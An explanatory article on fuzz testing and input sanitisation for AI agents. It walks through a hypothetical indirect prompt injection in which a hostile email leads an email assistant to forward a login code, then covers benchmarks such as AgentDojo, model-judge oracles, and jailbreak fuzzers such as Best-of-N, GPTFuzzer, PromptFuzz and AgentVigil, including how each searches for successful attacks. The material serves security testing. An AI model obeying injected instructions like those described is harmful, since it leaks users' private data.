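# Fuzz testing and input sanitisation for AI agents that act on natural language

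## What do fuzz testing and input sanitisation do, and what changes when an agent reads the input?

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is automated software testing that runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for failures. Input sanitisation rejects, alters or encodes untrusted input so that it cannot do harm where a program uses it. Programmers developed both for software whose input has a formal grammar, such as an image file, a network message or a database query. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, chooses a tool call (a structured request to run a function, for example one that sends an email), reads the result and continues until it has finished a task. Much of the text it reads is ordinary prose, which has no formal grammar to distinguish valid paragraphs from invalid ones, or instructions from remarks.

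### From line noise to coverage-guided fuzzing

Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin–Madison set the first fuzzing project in autumn 1988, as an assignment for a graduate course on operating systems. The idea came during a storm, when rain on the telephone line added stray characters to the commands that one of the researchers was typing from home. These characters crashed basic system programs that should have returned an error message. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989), published in *Communications of the ACM* in December 1990, reports the experiment that followed. The researchers wrote a program called fuzz, which generates random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities, including text editors, compilers and mail programs, across seven versions of UNIX. On the six versions that they tested at length, between 24 and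 33 per cent of the utilities crashed or hung.

A run counted as a failure only if the utility crashed or hung. Any other run counted as a success, whatever the utility printed. Testers call such a rule an oracle. This one required no knowledge of what a utility was for. A crash left a dump of the utility's memory on disk, so a script could detect crashes by looking for that file.

Most of the faults were careless mistakes, typically copying input into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the input's length. A more unusual fault occurred in the C shell, a program that runs typed commands. When the shell could not find an earlier command that the user had asked for, it put the user's text in an error message and passed the message to a printing function that treats percent signs as formatting instructions. If the user's text contained a percent sign, the function treated it as an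 instruction, and the shell crashed. Miller and colleagues suggested using a simpler function that prints the message without interpreting it.

Purely random input has an obvious limit: most programs reject it at the first check, so the code behind that check never runs. Coverage-guided fuzzers get further by watching which parts of the program each input reaches. The best known is AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013 and which volunteers have continued since 2017 as AFL++. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026), a course chapter, explains how it works. A special compiler first inserts small probes into the program, so that every run leaves a record of the jumps between blocks of code. Then the loop starts:

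1. Choose a seed. A seed is an input from which the fuzzer makes new ones. The tester supplies at least one, and the fuzzer keeps a queue of these and of its own later finds.
2. Mutate it. The fuzzer flips bits, adds small numbers to bytes, overwrites bytes with values that often cause trouble (0, −1, 127), deletes or duplicates stretches, or joins two inputs together.
3. Run the program on the result.
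4. Check for a crash or a hang. If there is a new one, the fuzzer saves the input that caused it.
5. Keep inputs that reach new code. If the record shows a jump that no earlier input produced, the mutated input joins the queue and becomes a seed in its turn.

The fifth step, keeping inputs that reach new code, speeds up the search the most. Suppose a program opens a file only if the first four bytes match a fixed marker. A random guess at all four bytes is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte reaches a new block of code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and then has to find only the next byte. Once it changes the right position, the odds of getting that byte right are 1 in 256.

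Fuzzing depends on speed. AFL++'s documentation, *The afl-fuzz approach*, recommends more than 500 runs per second, and its sample screen shows 27.4 million runs in eight and a half hours. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *VeriGrey* that OSS-Fuzz, a widely used fuzzing service for open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

### Four ways to make an input safe

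Fuzzing finds the places where bad input does damage. Sanitisation is meant to keep bad input from reaching those places, and programmers have four standard ways of doing it.

Validation compares the input with an expected format and rejects anything that doesn't match. A form that asks for a number from 0 to 10 accepts 7 and rejects 11. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, advises listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden, because the program then rejects any value the programmer didn't anticipate.

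A check can still miss a forbidden character if it is encoded in a different form. OWASP's *Codereview Data Validation*, guidance from a foundation for software security, gives the example of the full stop, which can arrive as the single byte 2E or as the pair C0 AE. A check that looks only for 2E lets the pair through. The remedy is canonicalisation, which converts every variant to the same standard form. University of Texas at Austin's *canonicalize validation* puts this conversion before the check, since otherwise an attacker can bypass the check by encoding the data.

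MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that validation is not always enough for free text, and gives the example of a surname that a program inserts into a database query. A sensible check accepts O'Brien because it is a valid surname. But in SQL, the usual language for database queries, the apostrophe ends a piece of text, so the database would read the rest of the name as part of the command. Escaping rewrites the dangerous character so that the database treats it as ordinary text. In SQL that means doubling the apostrophe, so O'Brien becomes O''Brien. Its weakness is that a programmer has to apply the right rule everywhere input enters a query, and OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* marks escaping, one of its four main defences, as strongly discouraged.

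The first choice on that list is the parameterised query, which fixes the command before the untrusted values arrive. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) shows one:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The question mark is a placeholder. The program sends the database this command first and the user's name separately, so the database will, as OWASP puts it, "always distinguish between code and data". It treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains. If an attacker types a complete SQL command into the name field, the database looks for a customer with that text as their name and finds none. GitHub notes that some parts of a query do not accept placeholders, so the programmer has to check input to those parts by hand.

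### What both methods take for granted

Fuzzing and sanitisation do different jobs, but they rest on much the same assumptions about the program in question.

Fuzz testing and input sanitisation both assume that the input format has a grammar. Escaping works because the rules of SQL determine which characters can end a piece of text. The fuzzer AFL++ needs no description of the input format, but it still benefits when the format is strict, because small changes to the input then make the program take different branches, which the fuzzer observes.

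Both techniques also assume that a program responds the same way each time it gets the same input. A programmer has to reproduce a crash before repairing it, and a string that is harmless in one query should be harmless when the same query runs again. The fuzzer AFL++ reports a "stability" score for how consistently a program behaves when it runs twice on identical input. Most programs score 100 per cent. If the score falls far enough, the fuzzer can no longer distinguish the effect of a mutation from random variation.

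The failure also has to be visible. A crash is visible, and so is a change in a query's structure caused by input in a name field, at least to anyone who compares the two versions of the query.

Finally, somebody has to know where input can act as a command. Security engineers use the term "sink" for a point in the code where a value has a dangerous effect, such as the line that sends a query to the database or passes text to a shell. Sanitisation depends on knowing the sinks more than fuzzing does, because the right escape for one sink is useless at another, whereas a fuzzer can find by chance a sink that nobody had noticed.

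Ordinary software sometimes breaks these rules. The C shell's programmers overlooked that its printing function was a sink, and a database asked for a random number takes a path through its code that varies from run to run. Still, the rules hold often enough for both methods to work.

### The agent's loop and a hostile email

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a language-model-based system that perceives its environment, keeps state between turns, plans a series of actions and changes its environment through tools. A language model without these capabilities only takes in text and produces text.

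An assistant that manages a user's email, for example, might have tools from its developer to search the inbox, read and send messages, and check the calendar. When a request comes in, ordinary code combines the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the request into one text. The model reads this text and writes either a final answer or a tool call. If it writes a tool call, ordinary code runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text, and the process repeats until it writes a final answer.

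Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when it arrives in the user's input and overrides the developer's instructions, and indirect when it is in material the agent retrieves, such as a web page or an email. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

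Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's five messages. One of them comes from an attacker. It begins as a routine note about an invoice, and further down it claims that the owner of the mailbox wants the latest message containing a login code forwarded to an outside address before anything else happens. If the attack works, it runs as follows:

1. The assistant calls its tools to find and read the five messages, as the user wanted.
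2. The mail software checks and decodes them. The hostile message is a valid email in plain English, so it passes.
3. Ordinary code adds all five messages to the text that already holds the user's request. Nothing in that text does the job of the placeholder in a parameterised query.
4. The model takes the attacker's paragraph for part of its task. It writes a call that searches for the login code and then a call that sends it. The outside address is well formed, and the assistant has permission to use both tools.
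5. The mail server delivers the message.
6. The assistant gives the user an accurate summary of the morning's post.

No program crashed, and every function returned normally. The form of the harmful tool call doesn't show that anything went wrong either, because the assistant would have written a call of the same form if the user had asked it to forward the invoice to an accountant.

Such an attack often fails. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar attempt on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, in which an attacker-controlled security scanner returned a plainly worded injection instead of scan results. The agent flagged the injection as suspicious and did not follow it. They attribute this to Google's training of the underlying models against prompt injection. Testers therefore need to find the wordings that succeed and report how often they do.

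### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on that question comes from one benchmark, AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues. It has four simulated environments containing invented emails, bank accounts, messages and bookings. An agent calls functions to read and change this data.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
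| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A user task is a request, such as paying the bill in a certain file, and can take up to 18 tool calls. An attacker goal is an instruction of the same kind, such as sending a security code to the attacker's address. Within each environment, the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal, which gives 629 test cases in the 2024 version. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 combinations.

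The hostile text goes into placeholders in the data. The designers put these where an outsider could realistically write something, such as the body of an email. To make sure the agent would read them, they used a list of the tool calls each task requires. An attack is a function that takes a goal and returns text for each placeholder, so researchers can add new attacks without changing the rest of the benchmark.

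For every user task and attacker goal, the designers wrote a small program that checks whether the agent has achieved it. The check for a user task examines the agent's answer and compares the state of the environment before and after the run. The check for an attacker goal determines, for instance, whether the code reached the attacker's address. Some other benchmarks use a second language model to judge this. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against that because an injection that can take over the agent might also take over the second model. The drawback is that somebody has to write each check by hand.

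This testing produces two rates. The task success rate is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, measured both with and without an attack. Under attack, AgentDojo counts a task only if the agent completes it with no harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and it depends on what counts as an attack. Testers can count each hostile text separately, or they can count each goal once and record a success if any of several texts works. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 10 per cent rate per attempt would become 65 per cent over ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the gain is usually smaller than this formula gives. When Debenedetti and colleagues took the best of four wordings for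 each case, the rate rose by about another 10 per cent over their strongest single wording.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent isn't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. One goal in the Travel environment was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal data. It never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o, which often completed only one half of it. For this reason, AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, to check whether it can carry them out.

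The 2024 scores are out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four of the benchmark's environments.

### Which assumptions fail

The email assistant breaks each of the assumptions behind fuzzing and sanitisation to varying degrees. Repeatability is least affected, because testers can reduce the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. Coverage is affected more. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent runs the same surrounding code whether it reads or overwrites a file, so a record of which code ran shows almost nothing about what the agent did.

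| Assumption | Ordinary software | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Input has a grammar | A parser rejects malformed input, and specific characters carry the danger | Fails: any prose is acceptable, and a hostile request can use the same words as an honest one |
| Behaviour is repeatable | The same input nearly always takes the same path | Holds in part: the same email may lead to different tool calls on different runs |
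| Failure is visible | The program crashes or hangs | Fails: the login code leaves the mailbox and every function returns normally |
| Input becomes command at a known place | The programmer can list the sinks | Fails inside the model, where any sentence may act as an instruction; still holds for the code that runs the tool calls |

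## What counts as a failure when an agent does not crash?

Miller and colleagues could find the UNIX utilities that had crashed by looking for memory dumps on disk. An email assistant that forwards a login code to a stranger leaves no such file. To count that run as a failure, a tester needs a rule for deciding which messages the assistant should have sent. Software engineers call the difficulty of finding such a rule the oracle problem.

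Conventional programs can also fail without crashing, for example by printing a wrong total. Testers usually catch such failures by storing the correct output for a fixed input and comparing the program's output with it. This works badly for agents because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, one request can produce different answers on different runs, all of them acceptable.

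Testers mostly use three other kinds of oracle. A state check examines the environment after the run. A log rule searches the record of tool calls for a forbidden pattern. A model judge is a second language model that reads the transcript and gives a verdict. For the email assistant, suppose the state check looks for the login code in the attacker's mailbox, the log rule forbids sending anything to an address that the user did not name, and the judge decides whether the assistant obeyed the attacker. The verdicts can then differ on every run below except the first:

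| What the assistant does | State check | Log rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the code to the attacker | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Sends the attacker a message but leaves out the code | No failure | Failure | Depends on its instructions |
| Searches for the code, then stops | No failure | No failure | Depends on its instructions |
| Warns the user and quotes the attacker's paragraph | No failure | No failure | Sometimes a failure, wrongly |
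| Looks up the accountant's address and forwards an invoice there, as the user asked | No failure | Failure, wrongly | Usually no failure |

### Checking the state of the environment

AgentDojo's hand-written checks are mostly of this kind. An attacker can use the same method from outside. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu et al., 2025) describes sending a hostile email and then checking the recipient's inbox to see whether the agent sent the data. The result is only yes or no, so it doesn't show how close a failed attack came to succeeding.

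A check on whether an attack succeeded most often misses partial compliance. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* that AgentDojo records a successful attack only if the agent achieves the attacker's whole goal, so an agent that transfers money to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line counts as safe. They also scored the runs with a looser rule, which counts any state-changing call that contains the attacker's account number, address or similar identifier. Under this rule, the attack success rate per run for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 34 to 48 per cent in the Banking environment and from 60 to 68 per cent in Slack. The looser rule seems closer to the harm, since the user would presumably care more about the transfer than the subject line.

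Hand-written rules for measuring task success tend to reject successful runs. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 runs of web agents from five benchmarks. The benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9 per cent of the runs that the experts considered successful. One reason is that an agent can find a valid answer that the rule does not cover, such as a different listing for the same phone.

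The check is also a program and can have bugs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found one in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and change records in a database. Its scoring function runs the reference solution in the same database to work out the correct final state, and never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own runner is unaffected because it doesn't read the database again, but Chen's test program did, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. An agent that said goodbye without doing anything passed. When Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database, the success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent, and the agent with the highest score dropped to third place. Developers can catch many such errors by testing that the check fails a run that does nothing and passes the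 reference solution.

### Matching rules against the log

A log rule can catch an attempt that left no lasting change, but the result depends a lot on which part of the tool call the rule checks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark that recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, even though many legitimate tasks needed the same tools. Shaw scored 258 runs under attack first by tool name and then by arguments, the values the agent passed to the tool. The attack success rate per run was 21.7 per cent by name and 1.2 per cent by argument.

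The audit also found that 39 of the benchmark's 43 hostile texts had never reached the agent, although each counted as a trial. A log of what the agent read can expose this fault. The benchmark had reported a 62.8 per cent attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In Shaw's corrected tests, the model reached the hostile text in 41 of 43 cases and obeyed it in none. Shaw is the sole author and does not name the benchmark, so others will find the audit hard to confirm. Even so, the email assistant shows how false failures can arise, because a rule that treats every use of the send tool as a failure would flag most of the assistant's ordinary work.

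Even a rule that checks a tool call's arguments misses an attack that changes a value the rule does not cover. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which the attacker corrupts the user's own task instead of adding another. In one, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute according to the order record, which authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The agent uses the refund tool whether or not the attack succeeds, but code can catch the wrong amount because the tester knows the right one in advance. In 38 of the 90 cases, though, the harm is in free text, such as the body of an email, and no simple pattern will find it.

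Testers must also decide whether a blocked call counts as a failure. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only actions that the agent executed, so an assistant that tried to send the code but was stopped by a permission check is scored as safe. This is reasonable for measuring damage, but it omits the cases where the model obeyed and was blocked.

Rules that detect failures by searching an agent's output can misjudge an agent that only quotes the text they search for. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 14,560 tests on an open-source agent framework. Some of the attacks aimed only to make the agent print a marker string, but an agent that warns the user about the string may print it too. Their rule therefore counts an attack as a full success only when the marker dominates a short final answer,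 and treats a quoted or discussed marker as partial compliance at most. It still scores some honest warnings as partial compliance.

### Asking a model to judge the transcript

A model judge can read free text and recognise a warning as a warning, but its verdicts depend on how its instructions define failure. *Divide and Inject* (2026) instructs its judge to count an attack as successful only if the agent acts on the hostile text rather than just reading it, performs the right action on relevant content, and directs that action at the correct target. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* instructs a scoring model to accept any step towards the attacker's goal, including a commitment to pursue it. If the email assistant searches for the code and stops, the first judge should record a failed attack and the second a successful one.

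Ying and colleagues compared a rule with a model judge on the same 14,560 runs. Their totals for full success were close, at 5.6 per cent for the rule and 5.3 per cent for the model, but their totals for partial compliance were 2.0 and 7.3 per cent. No human labelled these runs, so it is unclear which was wrong. Success also varied with the attacker's goal. According to the model judge, attacks that only had to change the agent's output succeeded in 35.7 per cent of runs, while those that required a harmful tool call succeeded in 2.5 per cent.

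LLM judges can also score the same action in opposite ways. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent sometimes correctly passed a risky request to a human. The judges credited the agent for this in some cases and penalised it in others for not finishing the task.

### How often model judges are wrong

Researchers usually measure a judge by having people label a sample of the same transcripts. *SynChain* (2026) did this for attacks on computer-using agents, *TAMAS* (2025) did the same for attacks on groups of cooperating agents, and *Is it my preference?* (2026) for an attack on agents' memory. *SynChain* also hid the judge's verdicts from the labellers. *SARSteer* (2025) and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) studied models that only answer, the first with audio input and the second with harmful requests in different tenses and languages. *A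 Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised safety judges on answers that chat models gave under attack.

| Study | Human-labelled sample | Result for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| *SynChain* | 100 agent runs | 96.0% agreement; 4 false alarms, no misses |
| *TAMAS* | 140 agent logs | F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 100% on prompt injection, 75% on agents that contradict each other |
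| *Is it my preference?* | 200 attribution labels | 90.0% agreement; two people agreed on 88.5% |
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302 web-agent runs | Of the runs each of 12 judges called successful, experts accepted under 70% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 answers | 43 false alarms, 3 misses |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 answers | 10 false alarms, 26 misses |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 6,642 answers | Accuracy near 50% on a balanced subset, about what guessing would give |

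Much of the spread probably comes from the question judges are asked. They do well at deciding whether an agent sent a certain file to a certain address, which is a narrow matter of fact. Whether a long answer is harmful is a vaguer question, and people disagree about it too. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues therefore use code to extract the one field that matters and a model to answer a single yes-or-no question about it. People agreed with the combined scoring in 97.2 per cent of the sampled judgements.

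*A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, so its sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. This makes its result too pessimistic for an ordinary mix of transcripts, but still a fair warning about attacks, because a search for successful attacks also selects answers that look like successes. One attack in the paper, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variants of a request and stops when a judge marks an answer as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards. A fuzzer that keeps whatever its judge flags also selects for false alarms.

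The false alarms in *SARSteer* show where the quotation problem comes from. In all 43, the model refused and then discussed the topic, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous. An email assistant that explains the attack it has just declined produces very similar text.

When failures are rare, most of the flags from even a good judge can be wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are real failures, and a judge catches all of them but also flags 4 per cent of the harmless runs. It raises about 39 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Lù and colleagues found an extreme case when they asked judges whether web agents had taken unnecessary actions with possible side effects. Experts agreed with about 7 per cent of the flags from a judge based on GPT-4o mini. A stricter judge raises fewer false alarms but misses more. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports one based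 on OpenAI's o4-mini that, on one of the same benchmarks, was correct for 81.2 per cent of the runs it accepted as successful but recognised only 58.0 per cent of the successful runs.

### When the same input fails only sometimes

Even a perfect oracle would give different verdicts on different days, because the agent's behaviour varies. *AgentAssay* (2026) lists several causes: random word choice, model updates, varying tool delays and changes in the model's context. Setting the temperature to zero makes word choice less random, but the test then no longer matches an agent that runs at a higher temperature.

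Jia and colleagues measured how much outcomes vary by replaying AgentDojo runs exactly up to the step at which the agent read the injection, then letting the agent continue from that point several times. For three families of small models acting without written reasoning, two runs from the same point had the same outcome in 90 to 99 per cent of cases. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the figure was 65 to 94 per cent. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was only 77 per cent even without reasoning. These models are far from the current frontier, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

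The formula for repeated attacks also applies to repeated tests. If a fault appears with probability *p* in one run, it appears at least once in *k* independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 20 per cent, one run misses the fault 80 per cent of the time, and ten runs all miss it 10.7 per cent of the time.

| Rate per run | One run misses the fault | Ten runs all miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
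|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 10.7% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 90.4% | 299 |

The rate in this formula is for a single input, so a benchmark's average cannot replace it. In the Banking tests without reasoning, inputs that had worked once for the attacker worked again in 97 per cent of runs on average, while the other inputs worked in 6 per cent. Repeating inputs in these tests therefore adds little, and a tester would do better to try new ones. With reasoning, more inputs have success rates between these extremes, so repeating them finds more failures.

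**Reproducing a fault.** A conventional fuzzer saves the input that caused a crash so that a programmer can run it again. If an agent's fault occurs in 20 per cent of runs, the saved input will usually appear harmless on the first rerun. The tester therefore also has to save the transcript, and report the failure rate with the number of runs. The tool calls are easier to repeat than the model's choices. When Chen re-executed the recorded calls, all 33,402 results matched the originals character for character.

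Regression tests check that a repaired fault has not returned, and programmers normally run each one once. If a fault appears in 20 per cent of runs, a single run passes four times in five even if the repair did nothing. Ruling out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence takes 14 clean runs, and 50 clean runs are still consistent with a rate of nearly 6 per cent. *AgentAssay* therefore defines a regression as a statistically significant drop in quality. Comparing two versions takes larger samples. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attack cases per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 60 to 35 per cent. Averages over a whole benchmark are steadier than single cases. In Jia and colleagues' tests, they typically moved by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points between runs. Such variation can still hide a small effect, and one difference of 4.6 points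 had the wrong sign in 14 per cent of single-run comparisons.

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) tested 24 combinations of task, model and attack, with 50 runs of each. Each of the 1,200 runs used a new container so that nothing carried over from the last, and a person read every transcript. AFL++ at its recommended minimum speed would finish 1,200 runs in under three seconds. A model judge can read the transcripts instead, but it is also slow. *LogicHunter* (2026), which is about testing the software frameworks that agents run on, describes model judges as practical for only tens of test cases. The chance of a false alarm also grows with every repetition. If a judge wrongly flags 4 per cent of harmless runs, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe agent has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 50 runs. It is more efficient to apply a state check or an argument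 rule to every run, use the model judge only for what code cannot decide, and have a person read the runs that the judge flags and a sample of those it passes.

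## How does a fuzzer search through ordinary language?

AFL++ changes a few bytes of a seed, runs the program and keeps the new input if it reached new code. Researchers have applied this loop to language models and agents, but they had to replace both how it changes inputs and how it selects which to keep.

### Why byte edits and branch coverage carry over badly

Suppose a fuzzer flips bits in the invoice email from the earlier example, before the attacker has added anything. A few flips will misspell some words, and the assistant will summarise the message much as before. If the fuzzer flips enough bits to turn the message into gibberish, the assistant will probably report that it can't read it. An attack needs a plausible reason for forwarding a login code, and random edits will practically never produce one.

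Zhang and colleagues, who built the fuzzer VeriGrey, argue that byte edits break the grammar and sense of a text, so an agent would reject it. Their experiments did not test this, because both fuzzers used a language model to write the changes.

Branch coverage fails because the code around the model runs in much the same way whatever the agent decides. An injection that almost works on the email assistant therefore leaves the same record as one that has no effect. After a few ordinary requests, the fuzzer would probably have recorded nearly every branch of the surrounding program and would have little reason to keep later inputs. Measuring coverage inside the model's network wouldn't help, since the network performs the same kinds of calculation on any text.

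### Best-of-N: random edits in bulk

Random edits do work in one well-known case, the Best-of-N jailbreak. A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 such requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and randomly scrambled letters, switched capitals and added noise to characters. They sent altered versions of each request to a model until a second model graded an answer as harmful or they had tried 10,000 versions. People then reviewed every flagged answer.

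Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gave a harmful answer to 0.6 per cent of the requests when the researchers sent each one once, unaltered. With up to 100 altered versions of each request, the figure was 41 per cent, and with up to 10,000 it was 78 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 89 per cent. These attack success rates count a request as a success if any attempt worked, and the rate per attempt is far lower. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) repeated the attack on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with 5,000 altered versions of each of 159 requests. An automatic grader counted 26,946 of the 795,000 attempts as successes, or 3.4 per cent.

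Editing the requests contributes more to the attack's success than repeating them. When Hughes and colleagues sent the same requests 500 times unaltered, the attack sometimes succeeded, but with altered text it succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model. The attack also worked at temperature zero, although the success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

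If every request were equally hard, the formula for repeated attempts would turn Claude's 41 per cent over 100 attempts into more than 99 per cent over 1,000. The real rate rose much more slowly, presumably because some requests are far harder than others. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

Here ASR is the attack success rate per request, *N* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The two published rates for Claude imply that *b* is about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves the left-hand side. The formula then gives success rates of 41 per cent at 100 attempts, about 62 per cent at 1,000 and 78 per cent at 10,000. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the rate after 10,000, and for text their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.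 A tester can therefore estimate the success rate of an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts.

Best-of-N is closer to Miller's original fuzz program than to AFL++, because it keeps no seeds and doesn't use the results of one attempt to guide the next. Those results may be of little use, because the researchers found no relationship between the kind of edit and the request it worked on, and when they sent successful versions again at the normal temperature, only about 30 per cent of the answers were harmful.

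The method also has an easier task than a fuzzer for agents, because the original request already contains everything the attacker wants and the edits only have to get it past the model's refusal. In the email example, the edits would also have to supply a reason for forwarding the code. Attempts are also cheap because each is a single question and answer. Trying up to 100 versions of each request cost $9 on GPT-4o and succeeded for half of the requests. An attempt on an agent is a complete run with several model calls, so 10,000 attempts for each attacker goal would be very expensive.

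### Using a language model to write the changes

With fewer attempts available, each one needs a better chance of succeeding. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) keeps the structure of AFL but uses a language model to mutate the seeds, which are jailbreak templates that people had posted on the internet. Each template sets a scene and leaves a gap for a harmful question, so it can be reused with many questions. In each round, the fuzzer picks a template, rewrites it, inserts a question and sends the result to the target. If a judging model classifies the answer as harmful, the fuzzer adds the new template to the pool. Otherwise, it discards the template.

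Picking templates at random wastes attempts, because some work far better than others. One of GPTFuzzer's methods gives each template a score:

score = *r̄* + *c*√(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

The first term, *r̄*, is the template's average success so far. The second is a bonus for templates the fuzzer has rarely tried. *N* is the total number of rounds, *n* is the number of times the fuzzer has picked this template, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. After 100 rounds with *c* set to 1, a template that has succeeded half the time over 49 tries scores 0.93. One that has succeeded a fifth of the time over four tries scores 1.56, so the fuzzer picks it next despite its worse record. The method can still get stuck on the descendants of one early success, so Yu, Lin and colleagues also arranged the templates in a family tree and adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs,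 to spread the picks across its branches.

GPTFuzzer reached attack success rates above 90 per cent against ChatGPT and Llama 2 by the end of its search, even when it started with templates that had all failed. These models are now very old, but one of the paper's examples still shows why fuzzing is useful. A template that had worked on one version of ChatGPT stopped working after an update, then worked again once the researchers added text at the beginning. The update had blocked the original wording but not close variants of it.

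Yu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *PROMPTFUZZ*, applied the same approach to prompt injection. They state the difference from ordinary fuzzing directly: flipping bits won't do, because a mutation has to preserve the meaning of the text. Their fuzzer asks GPT-3.5 to make one of five changes:

- expand the text
- shorten it
- rephrase it
- combine it with another seed
- write something new in a similar style

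PromptFuzz first uses a small part of its budget to try every kind of change on every seed. It then concentrates on the seeds and changes that did best, and shows the mutating model examples of earlier successes. It also stops testing any text that has failed too often to reach a set fraction of the best success rate so far. The researchers set this fraction to half, so if the best text had broken 60 per cent of 150 defences, a new text would have to be able to break at least 45.

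The 150 defences came from Tensor Trust, a dataset of instructions that people had written to protect a secret access code. The best single text from PromptFuzz extracted the code from GPT-3.5 under 64.9 per cent of the defences. The best text from an adapted GPTFuzzer did so for 35.3 per cent, and the best of the 80 human-written seeds for 20.7 per cent. The researchers also tested GCG, which uses a model's internal gradients to calculate a string of characters, often with no readable meaning. They computed the strings on smaller open models, and the best one broke 0.7 per cent of the defences.

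The researchers also report coverage, the share of defences that at least one text broke. PromptFuzz reached 92.9 per cent, but the seeds alone had already reached 74.7 per cent. Much of the fuzzer's contribution was to combine texts that each broke some defences into a few that broke almost all of them. That took up to 150,000 queries for each of the paper's two tasks and cost about $30, which is cheap only because each query was a single short exchange.

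### AgentVigil: attacking agents from outside

AgentVigil, by Wang and colleagues, applies this method to agents. The attacker can change only the content that the agent reads, and learns only whether the attack worked. The fuzzer makes the same five kinds of change as PromptFuzz, using a small model, GPT-4o mini, to write them. It tests each new text on a sample of AgentDojo's pairs of user task and attacker goal. The text's score combines the share of pairs on which it worked with a bonus for pairs that no earlier text had broken, so a text that rarely succeeds can still be kept if it breaks a new pair. The fuzzer chooses which text to change next using a family tree and a formula much like GPTFuzzer's. Each test of a text also counts as a visit to its ancestors, which steers later choices towards less-visited branches.

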